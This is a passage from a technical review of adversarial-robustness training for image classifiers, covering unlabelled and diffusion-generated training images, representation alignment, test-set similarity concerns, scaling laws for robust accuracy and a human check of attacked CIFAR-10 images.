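| UAT++, 100,000 extra | WRN-34-8 | 86.04% | 59.41% | 52.64% |
| UAT++, 200,000 extra | WRN-34-8 | 85.85% | 62.18% | 53.35% |
| UAT++, 500,000 extra | WRN-34-8 | 78.34% | 58.04% | 48.99% |
| UAT++, 200,000 extra | WRN-106-8 | 86.46% | 63.65% | 56.30% |

The 4% figure is the 3.72-point difference between the first and last rows, but the network in the last row is three times as deep. At equal depth, the gain from the extra images was 0.77 points, down from five under the weaker attack. The deeper network may have been useful only with the extra images, but it was not run without them.

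Robust self-training held up better under AutoAttack, where it beat TRADES by more than six points. Carmon and colleagues warn that the two projects differ in too many ways to show which loss is better. The two teams also selected their images differently, which may matter more than the loss.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant images

Robust training tolerates many wrong pseudo-labels. Uesato and colleagues labelled 16,000 images with classifiers whose error rates ranged from 7% to 48%. The final model's robust accuracy barely changed until the error rate passed 23%. Even at 48%, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by 0.78 points for every extra point of label error.

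This fits the theory, because an image with the wrong label can still teach the model to keep its prediction stable, so pseudo-labelling doesn't need many true labels. With 8,000 labels, Carmon and colleagues matched the robust accuracy of fully supervised TRADES, and with 2,000 they came within two percentage points of it. However, the classifier they used to select the unlabelled images was trained on all 50,000 labels, so the true reduction in labels would be smaller.

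Images that belong to none of the classes are a different problem, because the model has to use capacity to make its predictions stable around them. In the Gaussian problem, if only a share α of the unlabelled inputs is relevant, the total number needed grows by a factor of 1/α², so four times as many are needed when half are relevant.

Results differ on how much harm irrelevant images do. When Carmon and colleagues replaced part of their set with random Tiny Images, a set that was 80% relevant worked about as well as the original. A completely irrelevant set gave adversarial training almost no benefit but did no harm. Networks trained for randomised smoothing, however, lost provable accuracy when none or only 20% of the set was relevant. Uesato and colleagues found that going from 200,000 to 500,000 images lowered clean accuracy by 7.5 points and robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack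 by 4.4 points, which they attribute to the larger share of irrelevant images.

Their selection method probably made this worse. They kept only images whose search keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class, which left about a million for "dog" and 50,000 for "deer" or "frog". From these, they kept the images that an ordinary ten-class classifier labelled with a probability above 0.5, but such a classifier can't reject an image that fits none of its classes. In the largest set, they repeated images from classes that had too few, to keep the classes equal in size. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier with an extra class for everything else, but many of their "frog" and "deer" images weren't frogs or deer either.

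Enlarging the set in stages and measuring clean accuracy on held-out labelled images each time can reveal irrelevant images. If accuracy falls as the set grows, the new images probably don't belong. Looking at a random sample from each class shows which classes are worst affected. The remedies are to raise the confidence threshold for those classes, to accept classes of unequal size instead of filling them up, and to give labelled images more weight. Uesato and colleagues also found it slightly better to pass labelled and unlabelled images through the network separately. Many networks rescale their activations using the average of the current batch, which unusual images distort.

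Copies of test images are harder to notice because they improve the score. In the first version of their work, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact duplicates of test images. Removing near-duplicates as well lowered robust accuracy by roughly 0.5 to 2 points, more than many new losses have raised it.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In 2020, the MIT group that created Tiny Images withdrew the collection and asked researchers to delete their copies. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found that it contained offensive pictures and used racist and misogynistic slurs as categories. The category names had come automatically from a dictionary database, and the images were too small and too numerous to check by hand.

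Both 2019 projects published their selected images, so anyone who has those files can repeat the training. Without the full collection, however, nobody can repeat the selection, try a better filter or test whether a larger set would help. The selected images also come from a collection that its creators have withdrawn, and neither project filtered for offensive content. SVHN, with the labels removed from its extra images, is a cleaner way to test a new method, though it is an easier dataset.

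Even before Tiny Images was withdrawn, Carmon and colleagues judged that it held few relevant images beyond the 500,000 they had taken. The leading CIFAR-10 recipes have since switched to generated images, and some work on larger networks uses web-scale image sets. The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists, from 2024, scores almost 16 points higher than robust self-training under AutoAttack, so the 2019 results now matter mainly for what they show about labels.

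### Adversarial self-supervised pre-training

Pseudo-labels are of little use when the unlabelled images show other classes, or when there are too few labels to train a decent classifier. Self-supervised pre-training avoids both problems by learning from the images alone. In the common contrastive form, the training code crops and recolours each image in two different ways, and the network turns each version into a vector z. The loss for one version is

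−ln [ exp(s(z, z⁺)/T) / Σ over k of exp(s(z, z_k)/T) ]

where s is cosine similarity, z⁺ is the other version of the same image, the sum runs over z⁺ and the versions of all other images in the batch, and T is a temperature. The loss is low when the two versions of an image have similar vectors and other images have different ones. The adversarial variant perturbs the pixels within the budget to raise this loss and trains the network on the result. Afterwards, one adds a classification layer and trains on whatever labels there are, usually with PGD-AT or TRADES.

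*ASTrA* (ICLR 2025) trains a second network to choose the settings of this attack for each image, whereas earlier methods used the same hand-picked settings for every image throughout training. It rewards the second network according to how the resulting attack affects the contrastive loss. The paper reports higher robust accuracy than earlier self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, a dataset designed for learning from unlabelled images.

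Self-training is still the more direct choice when the extra images show the right classes, because the network learns from the pseudo-labels which differences between images matter for the task. Pre-training on other classes can be less effective, even with true labels. A 2019 model by Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarially pre-trained on labelled ImageNet images, reached 57.7% accuracy in the PGD tests by Carmon and colleagues, about five points below robust self-training.

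## Adding generated images

The leading CIFAR-10 recipes now take their extra images from a generative model trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. The model can generate unlimited images, so nobody has to collect more or filter out irrelevant ones. Why this works is less obvious, because the generator has no other source of information about the classes.

### How old data can yield useful new images

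In some problems, generated data can't help. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, a learner estimates μ by averaging 25 training examples. If it then draws a million new examples from the estimated distribution and averages those, it gets the old estimate back with a little noise added, because the first average already used all the information about μ in the 25 examples.

Neural networks use their training data inefficiently, as robust overfitting shows. A generator trained on the same images learns how whole images vary, and an ordinary classifier learns to label clean images with about 96% accuracy. Generated images labeled by the classifier bring both kinds of knowledge into adversarial training. Each image adds a point around which the robust model must keep its prediction stable, and its label is usually right.

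Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, worked out when this is enough. They proved that a model with unlimited capacity can become as robust as if it had trained on the true distribution, provided that

- the ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly,
- the generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier, and
- the generator has some chance of producing images in every region where realistic images lie.

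Under these conditions, the generator may also produce many unrealistic images. Fitting these images uses up some of a real network's limited capacity, so a generator closer to the true distribution should help more.

Gowal and colleagues tested this with a very crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which look like coloured blurs. Adding these samples raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points when original images made up 80% of each batch, but lowered it when they made up less than 50%.

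The labels can be imperfect too. Gowal and colleagues labelled a million images from a much better generator with a classifier that was only 74.47% accurate, and robust accuracy still rose from 54.44% without generated images to 58.15%. With their usual classifier, which was 95.68% accurate, it reached 60.73%. In a toy problem in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Contrastive Guided Diffusion Process* (2022), a distorted distribution also did little harm. Learning from 20 synthetic examples, with class means shifted and then halved, gave 63.5% robust accuracy, compared with 64.0% from 20 real ones.

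### The 2021 papers

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, used Carmon and colleagues' training method but replaced the Tiny Images with a million generated images. The best images came from DDPM, an early diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

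They also found that augmentations such as Cutout and Mixup, which had added almost nothing to early stopping, help when combined with weight averaging. Averaging helps most when the model stays robust from one update to the next, and augmentation helps keep it robust. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), which grew out of the same work, adds that the averaged checkpoints have the same overall accuracy but differ on individual images, so averaging acts like a vote among them. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, raised the WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50% when used with weight averaging.

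Gowal and colleagues developed the other half of the work. They dropped CutMix, compared more generators and went up to 100 million images. To see how closely each generator matched real data, they took 10,000 of its images and found each one's nearest neighbour among 10,000 training images, the 10,000 test images and the other generated images. An ideal generator would split its neighbours evenly among the three groups. Robust accuracy is for a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from each source:

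| Generator | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is another generated image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% | 60.73% |

Robust accuracy rises as the split becomes more even. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found that diffusion models help far more than generative adversarial networks such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2. Its model reached 60.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a point above the original model of Carmon and colleagues, which used 500,000 real images.

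That comparison favors the generated images, because training had improved since 2019. When Rebuffi and colleagues used the same 500,000 real images in their own recipe, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.05%, more than two points above the result with a million DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues needed 100 million DDPM images and a much longer training run to reach 63.38%.

### The 2023 recipe

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept most of this training procedure and replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model whose images match real ones more closely. Their version of EDM is class-conditional, meaning that one can request an image of a particular class. For CIFAR-10 the recipe is:

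1. Train the diffusion model on the labelled training images, or use the published one.
2. To build a set of a million images, generate 500,000 for each class, score them by the confidence of an ordinary WRN-28-10, and keep the top 20% of each class. For larger sets, keep everything.
3. Label each image with the class requested from the generator.
4. Fill a fixed share of every batch with original images: 30% for the million-image set and 20% for larger sets.
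5. Train with TRADES at β = 5, using PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 and a label-smoothing factor of 0.1.
6. Keep a running average of the weights with τ = 0.995. After every epoch, measure robustness under PGD-40 on 1,024 held-out training images, and keep the best checkpoint.

An epoch still means 50,000 images, however many the generator has produced. At an original share of 0.3, it consists of 15,000 original images and 35,000 generated ones. A batch of 512 holds about 154 original and 358 generated images, and the epoch makes 98 weight updates. Generated images therefore don't make an epoch slower. (Papers call the 0.3 an "original-to-generated ratio", but it is the original share of the batch. The actual ratio is 3 to 7.)

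Over 400 epochs, the model trains on each original image 120 times and on each of the million generated images 14 times. Without generated images, it would train on each original 400 times, giving it far more opportunity to memorise them.

Wang and colleagues tested several parts of the recipe separately, on a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images. Class-conditional generation raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with generating images without a class and labelling them afterwards. Label smoothing added half a point. CutMix lowered robust accuracy by half a point. This does not flatly contradict the 2021 result, since Rebuffi and colleagues also found that adding CutMix to generated images helped only on a larger network.

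Filtering looks unnecessary. Getting a million filtered images requires generating five million, and training on all five million gave 64.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35% for the filtered million in a run of the same length. A confidence filter also tends to keep easy images, and earlier experiments showed that some of those don't need to be attacked during training. The main remaining reason to filter is to save storage, but five million CIFAR-sized images take up only about 15 GB.

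The best share of original images depends on the generator. It was 80% for the Gaussian blurs and 30% for a million EDM images. With five million EDM images, 20% beat 30% in all three training set-ups, but by at most 0.2 points, and repeated runs vary by about 0.1. With a good generator, any share from 20% to 30% should work.

Lowering β also reduces robustness less than it did without generated images. Reducing β from 5 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 91.83% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 63.35% to 63.03%. Values above 5 lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

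### Results on CIFAR-10 and other datasets

The scores below come from AutoAttack, combined with the MultiTargeted attack in the first three rows:

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| 1 million, DDPM, with CutMix | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 100 million, DDPM | WRN-28-10 | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
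| 1 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million, EDM | WRN-28-10 | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| 1 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 50 million, EDM | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Training with one million EDM images worked as well as training with 100 million DDPM images, took a fifth of the epochs, and gave 3.6 points higher clean accuracy. The EDM images also did slightly better than the 500,000 real images from the 2021 tests.

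In the 2023 results, accuracy rose from 63.35% to 70.69% as the number of images, the network and the length of training all changed, though the rise is often quoted as an effect of more images. Wang and colleagues isolated the number of images by training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with each amount. AutoAttack accuracy was 54.37% with no generated images, 58.85% with 100,000, 62.76% with 500,000, 63.35% with a million and 64.53% with 50 million. Going from one million to 50 million added only 1.2 points.

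Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the network's limited capacity, but the training run may also be too short. At 35,000 generated images per epoch, a 400-epoch run draws 14 million in total, so it never uses most of a set of 50 million. A larger set helps only in a longer run. With 20 million generated images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%, even at the best checkpoint.

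A run therefore needs no more generated images than the number of epochs times the number of generated images per epoch. For example, a 100-epoch run with an original share of 0.3 can use at most 3.5 million generated images.

Adding enough generated images also eliminates robust overfitting. Without them, AutoAttack accuracy fell by nine points between the best and final checkpoints. With 500,000 or more, the two checkpoints differed by at most 0.15 points, so early stopping is only a precaution.

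The larger network accounts for most of the remaining difference. The WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many weights as the WRN-28-10. With 50 million images, it scored 3.5 points higher, in a training run that was a quarter longer.

On CIFAR-100, the WRN-70-16 with 50 million images reached 42.67%, compared with 34.64% for the best earlier model without outside data. RobustBench ranks it first on that dataset, ahead of entries from 2024. One of those entries has a higher AutoAttack score, but a different attack lowers its accuracy to 42.25%. On SVHN, 50 million images raised a WRN-28-10 from 56.83% to 64.01%.

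The benefit of generated images can depend heavily on the generator's own training data. On Tiny ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. With a generator trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy rose to 31.30%. Most of that larger gain comes from the extra real data used to train the generator. Tiny ImageNet is also a subset of ImageNet, so the ImageNet generator may have trained on Tiny ImageNet's test images unless someone removed them. Robust accuracy on ImageNet itself was harder to improve at first. Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the improvements from earlier attempts as limited.

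### Diffusion representation alignment

Once its images are on disk, the diffusion model plays no further part in the 2023 recipe. Huang and colleagues put it to use during training as well. To remove noise from an image, a diffusion model has to work out what the image shows, and its internal activations encode this. Their method, diffusion representation alignment (DRA), trains the classifier to form similar representations, even from attacked images. Each update goes as follows:

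1. Attack the image x as usual to get x′.
2. Add a small amount of noise to the clean image and pass it, with its class label, through the frozen diffusion model. Average the activations of a middle layer over all positions in the image to get a vector d.
3. Pass x′ through the classifier and take the vector h from which its last layer makes the prediction.
4. Map h to the length of d with a small three-layer network P.
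5. Minimise

TRADES loss − λ · cos(P(h), d)

with λ = 1.2, updating the classifier and P but not the diffusion model.

P and the diffusion model are used only during training, so they don't slow down the finished classifier. They make training on CIFAR-10 take about 4% longer. The method resembles LBGAT, which trains the robust network to match an ordinary classifier's logits on the clean image, but it replaces the ordinary classifier with a diffusion model trained to remove noise.

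The CIFAR-10 results include a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, which divides the image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels:

| Network | Generated images | Clean, without → with DRA | AutoAttack, without → with DRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% → 89.18% | 55.27% → 57.71% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% → 92.32% | 63.35% → 64.09% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% → 93.17% | 67.31% → 67.86% |
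| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 92.21% → 93.26% | 66.41% → 67.68% |
| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 94.35% → 95.13% | 71.31% → 72.03% |

DRA improved both clean and robust accuracy in every comparison. With 20 million images, its robust accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than IKL's, but its clean accuracy was a point higher. As in the ADR comparison, Huang and colleagues did not retrain most of the baselines, so small differences in set-up could contribute to the gains. In the million-image comparison, repeated runs of both methods varied by about 0.1 points, well below the gain of 0.74 points.

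The gain from DRA was largest without generated images. Some overlap is expected because the same diffusion model supplies both the images and the representations, but the two seem to act differently. Huang and colleagues counted how many principal components of a classifier's representation are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Generated images reduced the number from 14 to 11, while DRA alone raised it to 42.

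Several controls test whether the diffusion model is essential. In the most informative one, Huang and colleagues trained the same encoder architecture as a classifier on equally noisy images and used its activations as the target. AutoAttack accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the 63.35% of the recipe without alignment. The architecture, the noise and the class information are therefore not enough to explain the gain, and learning to remove noise seems to matter.

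The diffusion encoder itself was also adversarially trained as a classifier, without generated images. It reached 55.76%, two points less than the WRN-34-10 with DRA, and each epoch took 35% longer. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, also worked as a guide but raised AutoAttack accuracy only to 63.60%. The amount of noise added to the image made little difference, and all four levels gave between 63.91% and 64.30%.

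Huang and colleagues also tried features from DINOv3, MAE and CLIP, three networks trained without class labels, as targets on ImageNet. Training collapsed within a few epochs, even with λ reduced to 0.1. They suggest this happened because these networks never learned to handle noisy inputs. That may be right, but the features may instead have needed adjustment. Huang and colleagues had to correct two channels with abnormally large activations in the diffusion features for ImageNet.

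### Similarity to the test images

A generator that produces 50 million images will produce some that look very much like test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, argue that this gives models an "implicit information advantage", because they in effect train on near-duplicates of the test set. They report that

- generated sets are much more similar to the test set than the original training data is,
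- the test images that benefit most from generated data have the highest similarity scores, and
- training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the most similar 1%, can give robustness comparable to the full set.

They conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how well these models generalise.

The 1% result sounds the most damaging, but how surprising it is depends on the size of the full set. Wang and colleagues' 400-epoch runs show what smaller sets achieve when nobody selects them for similarity to the test images:

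| Full set | AutoAttack, full set | AutoAttack, a set 1% as large |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 64.53% | 62.76% |
| 20 million | 64.27% | 59.91% |
| 10 million | 64.19% | 58.85% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 55.71% |

The relevant control is a random 1% of the full set. Almost any 1% of 50 million images gives robustness comparable to the full set in a run of this length, but 1% of five million is no larger than the original training set, so matching the full set with it would be remarkable.

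Even if the 1% of generated images most similar to the test set clearly beat a random 1%, the result would need careful interpretation, because selecting those images requires looking at the test set and so gives the model information about it. The experiment would show how valuable that information is, but not that the full set of generated images contains it.

Leakage, unlike similarity, means that information about particular test images reached the model by a route other than learning what such images generally look like. This could happen if the generator had trained on test images, if the training set contained near-duplicates of them, or if researchers chose their settings by test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 version of EDM trained only on the training set. Wang and colleagues compared values of β and other settings by test accuracy, but most of the differences were under one point, while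 generated images raised robustness by about 13 points.

Even without leakage, a generator that has learned the distribution the test images came from should produce some images close to them. A set a thousand times larger than the original has a thousand times as many chances to include such matches. Fifty million new photographs of the same kinds of objects would also contain many of them.

The neighbour counts from 2021 support this reading for DDPM. The nearest neighbour was a training image for 29.29% of its images and a test image for 29.17%. If DDPM had copied its training data, training images would be the nearest neighbour far more often than test images, as they were for Mixup (90% against 4%). Rebuffi and colleagues ran a similar count, with a different measure of similarity, on the real images that Carmon and colleagues had selected. Of these, 30.12% were nearest to a training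 image and 29.20% to a test image, even though Carmon and colleagues had removed near-duplicates of the test set, so an almost even split is not a sign of leakage.

The correlation between similarity and benefit is also ambiguous. Typical images, such as a ship seen from the side against blue water, have many close matches in any large set and may be easier to classify robustly anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers could pick half of the test images at random, remove the generated images closest to them, retrain, and compare robustness on the two halves. If robustness fell only on the chosen half, the close matches would be responsible for the part of the gain that was lost.

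But this would still not show that the scores are inflated, because new images of the same kind would have close matches too. To decide that, one needs test images that played no part in developing the recipes. *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a study of language models, provides a suitable measure, which it calls the Inflation Score. Applied to robust accuracy, it would be

(test − new images), with generated data − (test − new images), without generated data

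Subtracting the second gap matters because a model may do worse on newly collected images for reasons unrelated to generated data. Suppose a model trained without generated images scores 54% on the test set and 48% on the new images. If adding generated images raises these scores to 67% and 61%, the inflation is zero and the model has learned something general. If the scores instead rise to 67% and 52%, the inflation is nine points, and only four of the 13 points gained on the test set carry over to the new images. The language-model study found that synthetic data resembling a benchmark can inflate scores as much as training on the test set itself, so the outcome for images is uncertain.

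Another check takes less compute because it requires no training. One can measure how far each test image and each new image is from its nearest generated image. If the distances are about equal for the two sets, the generated images give no special advantage on the test set. Collecting comparable images is harder now that Tiny Images has been withdrawn, but researchers building a new dataset could set aside a second test set and keep it unpublished until others have trained their generators and classifiers.

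## Dividing compute between model size and data

The 2023 recipe reached its best CIFAR-10 score by enlarging the image set, the network and the training run together. But with fixed compute, a network twice as large can train on only half as many images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 CIFAR-10 models to find the best way to divide compute between network size and data. They used the results to derive scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Developers of language models already used such laws to plan their training runs.

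### The grid of networks and images

The grid combined eight WideResNets of 6 to 316 million weights with seven sets of generated images, whose FID ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. FID measures how far the distribution of generated images is from that of real ones, so lower is better. The team deliberately made poor images by running EDM, the diffusion model from the 2023 recipe, for as few as 5 denoising steps instead of 20. The best images came from two newer methods, PFGM++ and discriminator guidance.

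The team trained each network on 5, 10 and 30 million images from every set, and on 70 and 100 million from four of them. Models saw almost every image only once, so longer runs used more new images. The rest of the training followed the 2023 recipe. To save time, the team measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack.

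### A formula for the loss

With N for the number of weights and D for the number of images seen in training, the fitted formula is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B′/D^0.23 + E′

where B′ = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28 and E′ = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. Lower-quality images raise E′ and shrink the second term, because adding more of them would help the model less.

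Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to 40 runs on their best images and the two FID exponents to runs on three of the EDM sets. The formula then accurately predicted losses on two sets not used in the fit. It worked poorly on the worst images, for which they wrote a more complicated version. They also excluded runs that trained small networks on very large image sets, because those runs did worse than the formula predicts.

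The formula can also be checked against the 2023 results for a WRN-28-10, which has 36 million weights and was trained on 20 million generated images for either 400 or 2,400 epochs. At 50,000 images per epoch, it saw 20 million images in the short run and 120 million in the long one. After subtracting one percentage point to convert to AutoAttack, the formula predicts 63.0% and 66.9%; the actual scores were 63.69% and 67.31%. This supports the suspicion that short runs, rather than the network's limited capacity, caused much of the plateau in the 2023 experiments.

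### Working out an allocation

The compute for a run is approximately

FLOPs = 7,822 · N · D

The usual factor for language models is 6. The factor is much larger here because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image, and because the ten-step attack multiplies the arithmetic per update by about nine.

A fixed budget therefore fixes the product of N and D. At the best split, 1% more weights would lower the loss by as much as 1% more images:

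0.24 · 6.69/N^0.24 = 0.23 · B′/D^0.23

Solving the two equations together gives the best N and D for any budget. Take 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about what the 2023 recipe used for its WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights and saw 100 million images. The published constants are rounded, so these answers are approximate:

| FID of the images | Best network | Images seen | Robust accuracy (PGD-40) | Accuracy with unlimited N and D |
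|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.79 | 177 million weights | 151 million | 65% | 76% |
| 1.65 | 93 million weights | 287 million | 71% | 84% |
| 0 | 52 million weights | 513 million | 75% | 90% |

Better images make it worthwhile to train a smaller network on more of them. By this formula, the 2023 network was nearly three times too large for its compute budget. At the model size and number of images actually used, 1% more images would have lowered the loss 1.6 times as much as 1% more weights.

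However, the optimum is fairly flat, so moving from the 2023 split to the best one raises predicted accuracy by only 0.4 points. The best split reaches the 2023 split's loss with about 23% less compute. Improving the images matters more. At this budget, going from an FID of 1.65 to perfect images would help as much as using about 30 times the compute.

With images of current quality, a reasonable rule is to train on three to four images per weight, counting repeats. For a WRN-28-10, that means 110 to 140 million images, or 2,200 to 2,900 CIFAR-10 epochs. If the finished model has to run with little compute, it makes sense to use a smaller network than this rule gives. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training compute.

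### How image quality changes the exponents

The team also estimated the best split without assuming a formula for the loss. At each level of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its N and D. They then fitted a power law to each:

| Images | Best N grows as | Best D grows as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor (FID 35.54) | FLOPs^0.73 | FLOPs^0.27 | 5.4 times the weights, 1.9 times the images |
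| Good (FID 1.76) | FLOPs^0.56 | FLOPs^0.43 | 3.6 times the weights, 2.7 times the images |

Most of the extra compute should go to a larger model when the training images are poor. With good images, model size and the amount of data should grow at closer to the same rate, as in the Chinchilla study of language models.

The set-up may exaggerate this shift. The poor set held at most 30 million images and the good one 100 million, so with poor images the largest compute budgets could only be used for larger networks. The formula avoids part of this problem because it uses every run rather than only the best run at each compute level. Its exponents are 0.48 for N and 0.52 for D regardless of image quality, but it still gives a smaller optimal network for better images. All the methods indicate that the 2023 network was too large.

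### The 2024 record and the predicted ceiling

To test the scaling laws, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, using the same amount of compute as the 2023 WRN-70-16. It scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, against 70.69% for the WRN-70-16, which is more than three times as large. According to the formula, the new split between model size and data explains only 0.4 points of that 0.9-point gain. Newer generators and less repetition of images may account for the rest. Matching the 2023 score took 20% less compute, close to the 23% reduction calculated from the formula.

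Their best model, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million weights, was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. These were drawn from 300 million distinct generated images, with one original CIFAR-10 image mixed in for every seven. The model reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy, a record at the time. (Another 2024 model in Bunzel's list scores 75.28%.) Another of their networks reached 71.7% after training only on 300 million generated images, each used once. Pan and colleagues' similarity objection also applies to these scores, which were obtained with six times as many generated images as in 2023.

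Further progress by scaling looks slow. Once N and D are well balanced, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 370 times the compute. Near 71% accuracy, that would add about six points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with perfect images. By the formula, that much compute corresponds to a network of nearly three trillion weights trained on about 45 trillion images. The training would take 25,000 leading 2024 graphics processors about 3,000 years.

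Many runs support the finding of slow returns near today's scale, but predictions far beyond it are much less certain. The grid covers about three powers of ten in compute, and 10³⁰ is almost ten powers of ten beyond its largest run. The ceiling also depends on the formula. The more complicated version raises the floor from 0.48 to 0.52, which lowers the ceiling from 90% to 87%.

Converting loss into accuracy adds another uncertainty. The team used a straight line fitted to its own models:

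accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

At zero loss this gives 126%, so the real relationship must flatten somewhere. If it flattens before the loss falls to 0.48, the ceiling is below 90%.

An FID of zero doesn't guarantee perfect training images, because a generator that only copied the 50,000 originals would have an FID near zero and add no new data. The 90% figure assumes that generators keep producing new images as their FID improves.

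### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% might come from a flaw in the formula or from attacked images that are impossible to classify correctly. The usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change what an image shows. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then classified the clean versions.

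On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the clean ones. If they had classified all the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 classified 44% correctly, which would give it 85.31% overall.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had added recognisable features of another class, such as a bird or a deer. The other invalid images showed nothing recognisable.

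The paper says that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but that figure is the average human error, 9.5%. The direct count is 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set. Part of the human error is also unrelated to the attack, since people misclassified about 11% of the clean versions. Those mistakes account for about 300 images, or three of the 9.5 percentage points.

Other features of the study limit what one can conclude from it:

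- All three people worked on the project, and their answers after seeing the clean images might have benefited from having already seen the attacked ones.
- Nobody showed them the 7,371 images that the model got right, and they would probably have missed a few.
- The attack targeted the network and not the people, so the 90.46% doesn't measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them.

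The match between human accuracy and the ceiling could be partly a coincidence. The ceiling applies to a hypothetical model trained on unlimited perfect images, and an attack on that model would produce different images from the ones people saw.

The evidence that invalid images exist is stronger than the evidence for their exact number, because anyone can inspect the examples. These images make the benchmark harder than it should be. Without the 727 images, the record model's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the team looked for invalid images only among the model's mistakes, so removing them could only raise its score. The attack also produces different images for each model, so a fair leaderboard would need either the same check for every entry or an attack that leaves the true class recognisable.

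Training attacks can cause the same problem. In one example, ten PGD steps changed an image of a horse into one that people might take for a dog, while the training label remained "horse". This fits the idea that robust overfitting comes partly from memorising labels that no longer match the attacked images.

### A less favourable estimate of the returns on compute

Poor returns had already appeared in a study from the year before. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10. They varied the network, the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and added a million generated images to some of the runs. They then took the most robust model at each level of compute and found that

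AutoAttack accuracy = 50.86 · FLOPs^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. The exponent has only one significant digit, so the true gain could be 50% larger. The laws from 2024 predict that accuracy near 71% rises by about three points with ten times the compute, which is still slow but roughly twice as much.

The difference probably comes from how each study used the extra compute. The 2024 grid used it for larger networks and new images. The 2023 runs used much of it for more attack steps or more passes over the same images, and no run had more than a million generated images. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves found that extra compute helped much more in the runs with generated images.

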